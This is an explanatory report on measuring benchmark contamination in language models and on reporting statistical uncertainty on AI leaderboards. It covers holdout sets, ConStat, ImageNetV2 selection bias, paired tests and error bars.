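A standard error of 8 points also makes the band easy to fall inside. Its half-width is 15.7 points, so a model whose true accuracy is 10 points lower on the new set would still fall inside about three times in four. An equivalence test would correctly require evidence that the gap is small, but it would need far more questions.

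Old models can also score the same on two sets of questions that differ in difficulty for a stronger model, and adding more questions would not fix this. Haimes and colleagues compare this to a primary-school pupil taking two mathematics tests. One covers everything up to the end of secondary school, and the other replaces the secondary-school questions with university ones. The pupil gets about the same score on both, although an older student would find the second much harder. To get more out of the old models, the researchers gave them example questions, used a prompt that encourages truthful answers and let them choose several options. These steps help, but the researchers still can't tell from the old models' scores how hard the questions are for GPT-4.

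The new questions could plausibly be harder for a knowledgeable model, because each had to be about a misconception that TruthfulQA did not already cover. If TruthfulQA had used the best-known misconceptions, the later writers would have been left with more obscure ones. If this made the new set 8 points harder for all current models, the gaps due to exposure would be 5.1 points for GPT-3.5, 3.1 for GPT-4 and 0.5 for Mistral 7B.

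Passing is also weaker evidence if the set was revised until it passed. Some revisions make the sets more alike, but others may change the result only by chance, and the process stops at the first pass.

Haimes and colleagues list other limitations. They applied the method to only one dataset and can't guarantee it works for others. The assumption of a common source may fail if the content of the original benchmark changes over time, and a close imitation also copies the original's biases. They still conclude that evaluation gaming, their term for anything that raises benchmark scores above practical performance, is "undeniably occurring". The exact matches and the gaps make exposure likely, but the conclusion is too strong because the tests could have missed a difference in difficulty of several points.

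### GSM1k and the meaning of a drop

GSM1k is a lookalike for the arithmetic benchmark GSM8k. In the final version of their study, Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy is up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, compared with 13 in an earlier version. They did not test the drops for significance. The GSM8k test set has 1,319 questions and GSM1k has 1,205, so the standard error of the gap is at most 2.0 points, and an 8-point drop is at least four standard errors from zero. Chance is a poor explanation for the largest drops, even after correcting for the many models tested.

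The evidence that GSM1k and GSM8k are equally difficult is better than the evidence for Retro-Misconceptions, but still incomplete. In one check, people saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k and tried to identify the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, against 20% expected from guessing (p = 0.11). Two models trained only on data from before GSM8k's release, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets, but such weak models have the same problem as the pupil in the example.

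The leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k, and several Claude models did slightly better. This is evidence that GSM1k isn't much harder, since a much harder test should have lowered their scores too. But the evidence is weakened by their scores being close to 100%. If harder questions reduced the log-odds of a right answer equally for all models, a drop from 59% to 51% for one model would correspond to a drop of only about 2 points for a model at 95%.

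Haimes and colleagues applied their own tests to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. BERT distinguished them from GSM8k problems slightly but significantly better than chance, and the test of meaning gave a p-value of 0.03 for GSM8k, so GSM1k did not qualify as a retro-holdout. This result doesn't show that GSM1k is harder than GSM8k, because a classifier can recognise a set by names or phrasing that have no effect on difficulty. Two sets with the same style can also differ in difficulty. The comparison involved 1,369 problems, so it could detect smaller differences than a test with about 120 entries.

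Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct signs of memorisation. They calculated how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test questions, on the assumption that a model gives higher probability to text it has seen. Models that found the text more probable tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.03), which the study's abstract mislabels as a squared correlation. This supports leaked questions as part of the explanation, but several models do not fit:

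- Mixtral-8x22b gave GSM8k the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their gaps were similar.
- Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its training used a second model that grades steps of reasoning, which may have passed on information about GSM8k solutions.
- The Llemma models gave the questions a high probability but had almost no gap. Their training data is public and includes a few GSM8k examples.

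Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably not the full explanation for the gaps. Developers may also have collected training data that resembles the benchmark, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores. The absence of a gap does not rule out leaked questions either, as the Llemma models show. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a gap does not mean that a model can only recite answers.

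### How selection made ImageNetV2 harder

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test of image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2. The new set has 10,000 images, so a drop that large could not be due to chance.

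The results suggest that accuracy fell on the new test set because its images were harder, rather than because models had been tuned to the old images for years. If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have dropped further, since their developers had more opportunity to adapt to the old set. But later models dropped less. Each point of improvement on the old set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

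Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets. Online workers had selected the candidate images that fitted a given label. An image's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who select it, predicts well whether models classify it correctly. Recht and colleagues measured this frequency with about ten workers per image, then chose new images so that the measured frequencies matched those in ImageNet.

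Ten workers give only a noisy measurement. Engstrom and colleagues explain the effect with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. To match the piles, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. By that measure the selected coins are identical to the rigged ones, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails. Similarly, an image with a high measured share probably has a lower true share if it comes from a pool of mostly poorer images.

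They also work out the size of this bias in a simple case. Suppose the true shares follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the original set and a Beta(α, β) distribution in the pool of candidates. With *n* workers per image, the true shares in the matched set follow a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × pool

If α and β are both 2, the average share is 60% in the original set and 50% in the pool. With ten workers, the matched set is 10/14 original and 4/14 pool, so its true average is 57%, even though its measured average is 60%. More workers reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it.

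To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. The earlier measurements had put ImageNetV2 ahead, by 73% to 71%. They then estimated how large the drop in accuracy would have been if the true shares had matched:

| Adjustment | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
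| Reweight images by the new measurements | 5.7 points |
| Also correct for noise by leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 points |
| Model the true shares directly | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last estimate, selection explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. Overfitting to the old test set could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but so could other differences between the sets.

The same bias can affect a lookalike for a language benchmark if its builders filter candidate questions by a noisy measure of difficulty. GSM1k's final filter avoided this problem because it matched the size of the answers, which is known exactly. But if builders keep the questions on which a few annotators or old models happen to score as they did on the benchmark, the set may be harder or easier than expected for the next model tested.

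### Comparing a model with reference models

Researchers don't need to prove that the two sets are equally difficult, because they can use *reference models* to account for a difference. They test both sets on models that probably had no exposure to the benchmark questions, then check whether the suspected model's gap is larger than expected from the reference models' results.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They define contamination as the inflated performance itself, whatever caused it, so their results describe inflation and not exposure as such. The procedure has five steps:

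1. Choose the suspected model, a group of reference models and a second question set. The second set can be a rewording of the benchmark, new questions in the same style or another benchmark for the same skill.
2. Score all the models on both sets, and add an imaginary reference model that guesses at random.
3. Sort the reference models' scores on each set separately and pair them by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the second set into the benchmark score that an uninflated model should get.
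4. Use the curve to predict the suspected model's benchmark score. The estimated inflation is its actual score minus this prediction.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with resampled reference models and resampled questions. The spread of the results gives a confidence limit and a p-value.

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the second set and 72% on the benchmark, a gap of 12 points. But judging by the reference models, the benchmark is much harder, and a model that scores 60% on the second set should score only 37% on the benchmark. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points.

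To validate the method, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated two models, Llama-2-Instruct-7b and Phi-2, in 70 training runs. They discarded nine runs because training became unstable. Each run trained the model on only half of a benchmark, so the gap between the two halves measured the true inflation.

| Second question set | Contaminated models | Detected by ConStat | Best rival method |
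|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded benchmark | 46 | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| New questions in the same style | 61 | 98.4% | 70.5% |

The rival methods had an advantage because the researchers tuned them on questions known to be clean. ConStat's estimates also tracked the true inflation closely (r² = 0.94). With new questions, ConStat missed only one model, whose true inflation was about 5 points. However, the models had trained directly on the benchmark, which exposed them to it more heavily than a few stray copies in a large body of web text would. Detection rates also don't show how often a method flags clean models.

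ConStat estimated that Mistral-7b-v0.1 scored 8.3 points too high on GSM8k, with a lower 95% limit of 4.5. Zhang and colleagues had found drops for the same model family on the human-written questions of GSM1k. ConStat also estimated that Llama-2-Instruct-70b scored 3.4 points too high on HellaSwag, a benchmark for which Meta, the model's developer, had reported contamination.

The choice of second set strongly affects the result. When the second set was MathQA, a different mathematics benchmark, Phi-2 appeared to score 36 points too high on GSM8k. Dekoninck and colleagues doubt that a leak explains this, because models could write out their reasoning on GSM8k but had to choose an option immediately on MathQA, and Phi-2's training had emphasised reasoning. The reference models correct for a difference in difficulty only if it affects them and the suspected model in the same way.

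The reference models may also have been trained on the benchmark, in which case ConStat measures only how much a model's score is inflated beyond theirs and is less likely to flag it. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral-7b-v0.1. They also used GPT-4 Turbo to write the new questions, so the method would be unreliable for that model, which may score higher on questions it wrote.

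A *difference-in-differences* calculation is a simpler version of the same idea. It subtracts the reference models' average gap from the suspected model's gap. Suppose all the models take two sets of 400 questions:

| | Benchmark set | Holdout set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Reference models, average | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Difference | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |

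The 12-point gap is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.0001, z test), but the reference models lose 9 points, which leaves an excess of 3 points.

To find the standard error of the excess, the analyst first subtracts the reference models' average score on each question from the suspected model's score. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.35 in both sets, the standard error is 0.35 × √(2/400), or 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the excess runs from −1.9 to +7.9 points, so there is no clear evidence of exposure. This interval treats the reference models as fixed. Resampling them as well, as ConStat does, would usually widen it.

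Subtracting percentage points works best when the models have similar accuracy. The reference models' drop from 74% to 65% is 0.43 in log-odds. The same log-odds drop would take the suspected model from 80% to 72.3% rather than 71%, making the excess 4.3 points instead of 3. ConStat doesn't require a choice of scale because it fits its curve to reference models across a range of accuracies.

### Random splits and uniform gaps

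Bandi and colleagues found gaps from −0.8 to +9.6 points between the public and private halves of MCP-Atlas, which were split randomly and have 500 tasks each. The largest gap, for an OpenAI model, is just over three standard errors from zero and remains significant after Holm's correction for 20 models.

The average gap is also hard to attribute to the shuffle. The provider averages imply an average gap of about 5.7 points across all the models. One model's gap has a standard error of about 3.0 points at a typical pass rate of 65%. If the correlation between models' gaps is 0.5, the average has a standard error of 2.2 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.009. With a correlation of 0.9, the p-value is about 0.05. Counting only how many models did better on the public half gave much weaker evidence, because it ignored the size of the gaps.

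Even so, Bandi and colleagues decline to call the gaps contamination, because sensitivity to the split or differences in how each provider's models were run could also have caused them. Their caution is sensible. They describe the split as both random and preserving the benchmark's mix of subjects and complexity, so it may not have been a plain shuffle. The tasks use live online services, whose behaviour can change between runs. Models that finished training before the public half appeared could serve as reference models. If they had the same gap, exposure to the public questions could not be the cause.

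Other benchmark builders report the correlation between public and private scores, which doesn't measure the gap between them. For *GreekMMLU*, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) released 16,857 multiple-choice questions in Greek and kept 4,948 private. Average scores on the two parts had a correlation above 0.998 across more than 80 models, and the researchers conclude that the private part faithfully reflects public performance.

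A high correlation is compatible with a large gap. If four models score 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% on the public part and exactly 10 points less on the private part, the correlation is 1. More generally, let public scores have a standard deviation of σ across models, and let the gaps have a standard deviation of *s* and be unrelated to the public scores. The correlation is then

r = σ/√(σ² + s²)

A high correlation between public and holdout scores shows only that the gaps vary little compared with the scores, because the correlation does not depend on the average gap. On GreekMMLU, public scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a correlation of 0.998 to 0.999 means that the gaps vary by about 1 point between models. This is useful evidence against a large boost for just a few models, but not against a boost that all the models share.

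The p-values for these correlations, some below 10⁻⁸⁰, are evidence only that public and private scores are related, which nobody doubted. The gaps would be more informative, because with sets of this size one model's gap has a standard error of only about 0.8 points.

*GIM* estimates each model's ability separately on its 615 public and 205 private problems, and reports the differences between the two estimates as well as their correlation. Across 47 model configurations, the median difference was 0.13 logits, or roughly 3 percentage points on a typical problem that a model has even odds of solving. All 820 problems were still private when the models were tested, so these differences give a baseline for the gap to expect when no questions have leaked.

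Small differences in estimated ability would not normally rule out a uniform leak either. *GIM* estimates the difficulty of every problem from the same models' answers. If all the models had seen the public problems, those problems would have been estimated as easier, and the ability estimates would have adjusted for it, so the two ability estimates could agree perfectly despite the leak. *GIM* avoids this because it fixed its difficulty estimates before publishing anything. The original 47 configurations therefore serve, in effect, as unexposed reference models for models tested later.

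*GIM*'s planned rule, which flags a model for review if its two ability estimates differ by more than two standard errors, may be too sensitive. The published 95% intervals for overall ability are about ±0.05 logits, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.06 for the difference between the two parts. The threshold would then be about 0.12 logits, so the rule would flag more than half of the 47 configurations, even though none had any exposure. The baseline suggests a better threshold of about 0.45 logits, or roughly 11 percentage points on the same kind of problem, which only 5% of the unexposed configurations exceeded.

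## How to report error bars on a leaderboard

Leaderboards often print an error bar around each model's score, but the same symbol can stand for several quantities. Suppose a model answers each of 500 items four times, with an average accuracy of 80%. If items and answers each contribute half the variance of a single score, as they do in Wang's model of typical benchmarks, the bar could be any of these:

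| What the bar covers | One standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer noise only | 80.0 ± 0.6 | 80.0 ± 1.2 |
| Item noise and answer noise | 80.0 ± 1.4 | 80.0 ± 2.8 |

The widest bar is more than four times as wide as the narrowest. Two of the others are nearly the same width, but the ±1.2 bar is a 95% interval for the model's accuracy on these 500 items, while the ±1.4 bar is a 68% interval for its accuracy on all items of this kind. Readers can't tell which one a leaderboard is showing unless it is labeled.

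The label "confidence interval" isn't enough. Epoch AI uses it for the bars in its main benchmark chart, which extend one standard error either way. In its example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.55 ± 0.03 over 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Under the same half-and-half assumption, answer noise alone would give a standard error of 0.6 points after 16 runs, while item and answer noise together would give 2.6 points, so the published figure seems to include item noise. But the standard deviation between single runs would be about 2.5 points, which also rounds to 0.03, so only Epoch AI's label shows that the figure isn't that standard deviation.

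NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors to state on a checklist which sources of variation their error bars capture and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. It accepts bars of one standard error if the paper labels them.

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues against one-standard-error bars even when they are labelled, because they cover the true value only about 68% of the time and people assume they almost certainly contain it. A 95% interval is the better default for a public leaderboard because many readers will look at the chart and skip the caption.

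### Overlapping bars

Two scores can differ significantly even if their 95% intervals overlap, though many readers treat overlap as a tie. Suppose one score is 400 right out of 500 (80.0%) and another is 373 right out of a different 500 (74.6%). The intervals run from 76.5% to 83.5% and from 70.8% to 78.4%, an overlap of almost 2 points, but a z test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.04.

The right basis for the comparison is the standard error of the difference. The two scores have standard errors of 1.79 and 1.95 points, so the difference has a standard error of

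√(1.79² + 1.95²) = 2.64 points

and a gap of 5.2 points is enough for significance. The bars separate only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, which is 7.3 points.

Bars of one standard error cause the opposite mistake. If the second model gets 380 right (76.0%), its bar ends at 77.9% and the first model's starts at 78.2%. The bars don't overlap, but the p-value is 0.13. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the p-value at which the bars just separate depends on their length:

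| Half-width of each bar | Coverage of each bar | p-value when the bars just separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 68% | 0.16 |
| 1.39 standard errors | 83% | 0.05 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 95% | 0.006 |

A leaderboard could draw 83% intervals so that a gap between two models' intervals corresponds to a significant difference at the usual 5% level. This works only for scores from separate sets of items, and readers who expect 95% intervals would underestimate the uncertainty in each model's accuracy. Reporting the difference between the two scores with its own interval avoids both problems.

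### Two models on the same items

Models on a leaderboard normally answer the same items, so the analysis should be paired. For right and wrong answers, the standard paired test is *McNemar's test*. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 items right and model B gets 385 right, a lead of 3 points. Their answers might combine like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 370 | 30 |
| A wrong | 15 | 85 |

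The 455 items on which both models are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the lead. It comes entirely from the other 45, of which A got 30 right and B got 15. If the models had the same true accuracy, each of the 45 would be equally likely to favour either model. Writing *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 15/√45 = 2.24

which gives p = 0.025. An unpaired test on the same scores gives z = 1.16 and p = 0.25, because it counts the shared difficulty of the items as noise. When the models disagree on only a few items, the analyst can replace the normal approximation with exact coin-toss probabilities. Here the exact p-value is 0.036.

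The result depends on how often the models disagree, which can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone. If A and B had disagreed on 121 items, split 68 to 53, the lead would still be 3 points, but z would be 1.36 and p would be 0.17. The 95% interval for the lead would be −1.3 to 7.3 points, compared with 0.4 to 5.6 points with 45 disagreements. If a leaderboard publishes only total scores, others therefore can't run a paired test.

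Pairing can matter a great deal. Wang notes that Meta's Llama 3 report gives unpaired 95% intervals of about 7 points on HumanEval, so by that method a gap between two models must be about 10 points to be statistically significant. Many of the gaps in the report are smaller.

Another of Wang's examples compares two training runs, started from the same checkpoint, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis can't distinguish their accuracies. A paired analysis gives z = 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raises z to 3.5. McNemar's test needs a single right or wrong result per task, so after averaging, the analyst uses the paired differences and their standard error.

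### How many shared items a ranking needs

The number of items needed to detect a lead of δ with 80% power in a paired comparison is

N* = 7.85 × σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one item, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For the example with 45 disagreements, σ² is 0.089 and N* is about 780. The 500 items were enough for a significant result this time, but they would detect a true lead of 3 points less than 80% of the time.

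For a benchmark with N items, Kotawala calls N/N* the *resolution ratio* and counts a pair of models as resolved if the ratio is at least 1. In the example, it is 0.64. When δ is the observed lead, the ratio is just the p-value in another form, as is power calculated after the test. Kotawala acknowledges this and recommends the ratio as a guide to benchmark size. The ratio is more useful when δ is a lead fixed in advance, such as the smallest lead that would affect a purchase.

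On 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. Kotawala then checked the formula on three real pairs by drawing samples of the recommended size 1,000 times. McNemar's test detected the difference in about 80% of the samples, as intended.

Related questions make rankings less certain. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters, the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs among the top ten models rose from four of nine to six. Fourteen clusters are few for such an estimate, but resampling whole subjects gave five or six unresolved pairs 99.9% of the time.

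Kotawala also warns about planning a paired comparison with a calculator meant for unpaired groups. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their results on single items have a correlation of 0.30. A paired comparison needs 1,028 items. A tempting shortcut is to take the calculator's answer per group and multiply it by 1 − 0.30. Kotawala's table of five tools gives these results:

| Tool or formula | Items per group, as listed | After multiplying by 0.70 |
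|---|---|---|
| Cohen's 1988 textbook | 736 | 515 |
| G*Power | 736 | 515 |
| pwr, a package for R | 736 | 515 |
| statsmodels, a Python library | 1,471 | 1,030 |

The fifth tool, Kotawala's own, calculates the paired requirement directly. Kotawala says anyone using one of the first three would plan for half the items they need. He attributes this error to the user's adjustment, not the tools, and does not claim to have found it in published evaluations.

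However, the entries of 736 look wrong. The formula for two unrelated sets also gives 1,471 items in each, and pwr's function for comparing two proportions returns about 1,470. Comparing one model with a fixed, known accuracy takes 736 items. A planner could well be off by a factor of two, but the error more likely comes from choosing a one-group calculation by mistake. A planner can check any calculator by entering 80% and 70%, which should return a little over 290 items per group.

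### Ranks and ties

Error bars on scores show the uncertainty in a model's rank only indirectly, but analysts can calculate an interval for the rank from the pairwise tests. Among *K* models, a model's best plausible rank is 1 plus the number of models significantly ahead of it, and its worst is *K* minus the number significantly behind it.

Suppose five models are tested on the same 500 items and every paired difference has a standard error of 1.34 points. With a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairs, a lead has to be about 3.8 points to be statistically significant.

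| Model | Accuracy | Rank | 95% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 82% | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 80% | 3 | 2–4 |
| D | 77% | 4 | 3–4 |
| E | 70% | 5 | 5 |

Because of the correction, there is at least a 95% chance that all five intervals contain the true ranks, as long as the normal approximation holds. The table also shows why it is hard to sort models into tied groups. The differences between A and B and between B and C are not significant, but A is significantly ahead of C, and no division into groups represents all three facts. A leaderboard can still list the models that are not significantly different from the leader, here A and B, if it makes clear that those models may differ from each other.

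*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on German-language public administration tasks and calculated how much of the resulting ranking was reliable. It computed a 95% interval for each score by resampling the items within each dataset, and called two neighbouring models distinguishable if their intervals did not overlap.

| Task | Distinguishable neighbouring pairs, of 38 | Models not separated from the leader, including it |
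|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 7 (18.4%) | 1 |
| Question answering | 2 (5.3%) | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 1 (2.6%) | 7 |
| All three combined | 6 (15.8%) | 10 |

The highest share in any of Dalerci and colleagues' analyses was 26%, for summarization on public datasets alone. They recommend reading the question-answering and topic-extraction rankings as broad tiers, but they consider differences of a single position meaningful in the summarization ranking. That is too generous, because 31 of the 38 neighbouring pairs in that ranking had overlapping intervals.

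These counts rely on the overlap rule, and the models answered the same items. If two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, their 95% intervals separate only when a paired test would give p = 0.0001 or less. A paired analysis would probably distinguish more pairs of models, although correcting for the number of pairs would remove some of them.

The counts also depend on how the benchmark combines its datasets. One internal summarization set has 40 items and the public sets have more than 800, yet each set counts equally. Weighting datasets by size would reduce the number of models tied for first in question answering from 16 to four. Dalerci and colleagues kept equal weights because the small sets were written for German administration and are less likely to have leaked. That choice is reasonable, since weighting by size would make the results more precise but less relevant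 to that use.

### Prompts and judges

Resampling items doesn't capture the effect of changing the prompt, or of using another model as the judge that grades the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures how much this omission matters. Leaving out the interactions, the variance of an average score over *N* items, *V* prompts and *M* judges is

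σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/M

Adding more items reduces the error from sampling items but not the error from the choice of judge. Suppose one judge grades 2,000 items, a model's accuracy is 50%, and scores vary between judges with a standard deviation of 3 points. The usual standard error is 1.1 points, which is 65% smaller than the 3.2 points obtained when the choice of judge is included.

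Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in two applications, one that graded the safety of AI responses and one that labelled political content. The corrected intervals were therefore roughly two to three times as wide.

More data can make the usual interval less reliable. Messing had three judge models score 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons with five prompts each, and treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt as the true value. Intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage in samples of 100 comparisons, but coverage fell to 78% in samples of 2,000 because the intervals had narrowed around a single judge's scores.

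The safety application used 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which funded the study. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Differences in prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. A full design with five prompts and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

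On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, items accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. The ordinary interval is therefore close to adequate for multiple-choice accuracy, provided the prompts work. Messing excluded a fifth prompt because many responses to it were cut off, since it didn't tell models to answer with a letter. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

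Whether an error bar should include variation from judges and prompts depends on what the leaderboard claims. A leaderboard that names its judge and prompt can leave this variation out, but its results then apply only to that setup. Messing's intervals allow for new judges and prompts, so they are too wide for a fixed panel, with coverage of 99% to 100% in simulations. In the accuracy gap between the benchmark and the holdout set, a judge's leniency largely cancels out if it is the same on both sets, but not if the judge is more lenient on familiar questions.

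### What leaderboards do now

Messing lists SWE-bench and Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, among the benchmarks that report no interval. Others, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test AI research skills, report only the variation between reruns of the same items. OpenAI does something similar in the reports that accompany its models, where it warns that the method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing advises treating such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

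Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how much this can change a ranking. Its published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and among 17 models they don't overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs. Messing's intervals also account for the choice of tasks and of *harness*, the software through which a model uses a computer, and they overlap for all 16 pairs. Requiring intervals not to overlap is again a strict criterion, but Messing also plots the paired difference for each neighbouring pair, which is a better way to compare them.

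Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The data for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, include lower and upper confidence limits for each model. When connection errors limited its test of DeepSeek-V3.2 to 100 randomly chosen FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI noted that the smaller sample made the standard error larger.

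Symmetric error bars work poorly for scores near zero. Grok 4 solved one of 48 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI reports as 2% (±2%). That bar runs from about 0% to 4%, and doubling its width would extend it below zero. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.9%, so the model's true accuracy could be five times the reported score.

Chatbot Arena fits a rating to each model from people's votes, and resamples the votes to get an interval around each rating. Wang points out that the rating pools a model's results against every opponent, so its interval can't show how precisely two particular models have been compared. The interval also doesn't show how much the top rank depends on a few votes. Messing cites a finding that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the leader.

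Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the number of items and repeats for each of the nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index, which makes a rough calculation possible. Four of them are small but together carry half the weight:

| Evaluation | Items | Runs per item | Weight | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2 (physics) | 40 | 5 | 10% | 6.1 points |
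| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% | 5.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 15% | 4.9 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% | 3.6 points |

The standard errors assume that each attempt is either right or wrong, and that items and answers contribute equally to the variance. Under the same assumptions, and leaving out AA-Briefcase, which uses ratings from pairwise comparisons, the index has a standard error of about 1.2 points for a model with 50% accuracy on every set. The four small sets contribute about 95% of the corresponding variance. The 4,000 questions in the two largest sets contribute about 2%, so adding more questions there would barely make the index more precise.

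Two models' index scores are computed from these same items, so the standard error of a lead depends on how strongly the models' results correlate. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error is again about 1.2 points, and a lead of 1 point could easily be due to chance.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST opened AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluation, for comment (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors instead of treating scores as absolute.

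In the second, the statistical report AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. In NIST's GPQA-Diamond example, the simplest standard error (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n) gave a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Mixed-effects models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

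In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued *Best Practice* (2026), joint advice for outside evaluators. It recommends choosing the number of items and trials to balance statistical power against cost. It requires the same scoring criteria for every model but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best a model can do. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding when one model is ahead of another.

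### One bar per model or one per pair

Wang argues that a single error bar per model can't in general support comparisons, because the noise in the difference between two models' scores depends on which two are compared. Suppose there are two families of two models each, all tested on 500 items. Models in the same family disagree on 25 items, so a lead of about 2 points is significant. Models from different families disagree on 121 items, so a lead has to be about 4.3 points to be significant.

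No set of error bars for these four models can separate if and only if a lead is significant. The two half-widths within each family would have to add up to 2 points, for a total of 4 across all four models. But if each model is paired with one from the other family, the half-widths in each pair would have to add up to 4.3 points, for a total of 8.6.

A leaderboard that drops per-model error bars loses useful information. Someone who needs a model with at least 75% accuracy wants an interval for that model, regardless of how other models score. Per-model standard errors are also enough for comparing scores from unrelated sets, such as a benchmark set and a holdout set. For 20 models, a chart can show 20 per-model bars, but not intervals for all 190 pairs.

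Wang found that the difference between two models typically has about the same standard error as one model's score. With 500 items and 80% accuracy, that standard error is 1.8 points, so a lead typically has to be about 3.5 points to be significant. As a compromise, a leaderboard can print the 3.5-point figure as a rough guide, keep a 95% interval for each score, and publish the answers item by item so that readers can run a paired test on the models they care about. The threshold for a particular pair may differ from the guide. In the McNemar example with 45 disagreements, a lead of 2.6 points would have been enough.

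### An example row for a benchmark and a holdout set

For one model tested on a benchmark set and an unrelated holdout set, the main result is the accuracy gap with its interval. A complete row could look like this:

| Benchmark set | Holdout set | Gap (95% interval) | Test | Models tested | Runs per item | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320/400 (80.0%) | 272/400 (68.0%) | 12.0 points (5.9 to 18.0) | Fisher's exact, two-sided: p = 0.0001; after Holm's correction, p = 0.001 | 10 | 1 | None |

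A note under the table should say that the interval is Newcombe's and covers item noise and answer noise. The corrected p-value assumes that this model had the smallest p-value of the ten. The counts let readers recalculate the rest of the row or apply a different test.

The last two columns show whether Fisher's test was appropriate. If each set had 100 passages with four questions each, and results within a passage had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the gap would rise from 3.1 to 4.2 points. The row would then give a clustered interval of 3.7 to 20.3 points and a clustered z test with p = 0.005, or 0.046 after Holm's correction. If each item were run several times, the row would give average accuracies and the number of items.

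The row should also include the average gap for reference models that had no exposure to the benchmark, if anyone has tested them. That average was 9 points in the earlier difference-in-differences example, which used the same two scores, so exposure could explain only 3 points of the 12-point gap.
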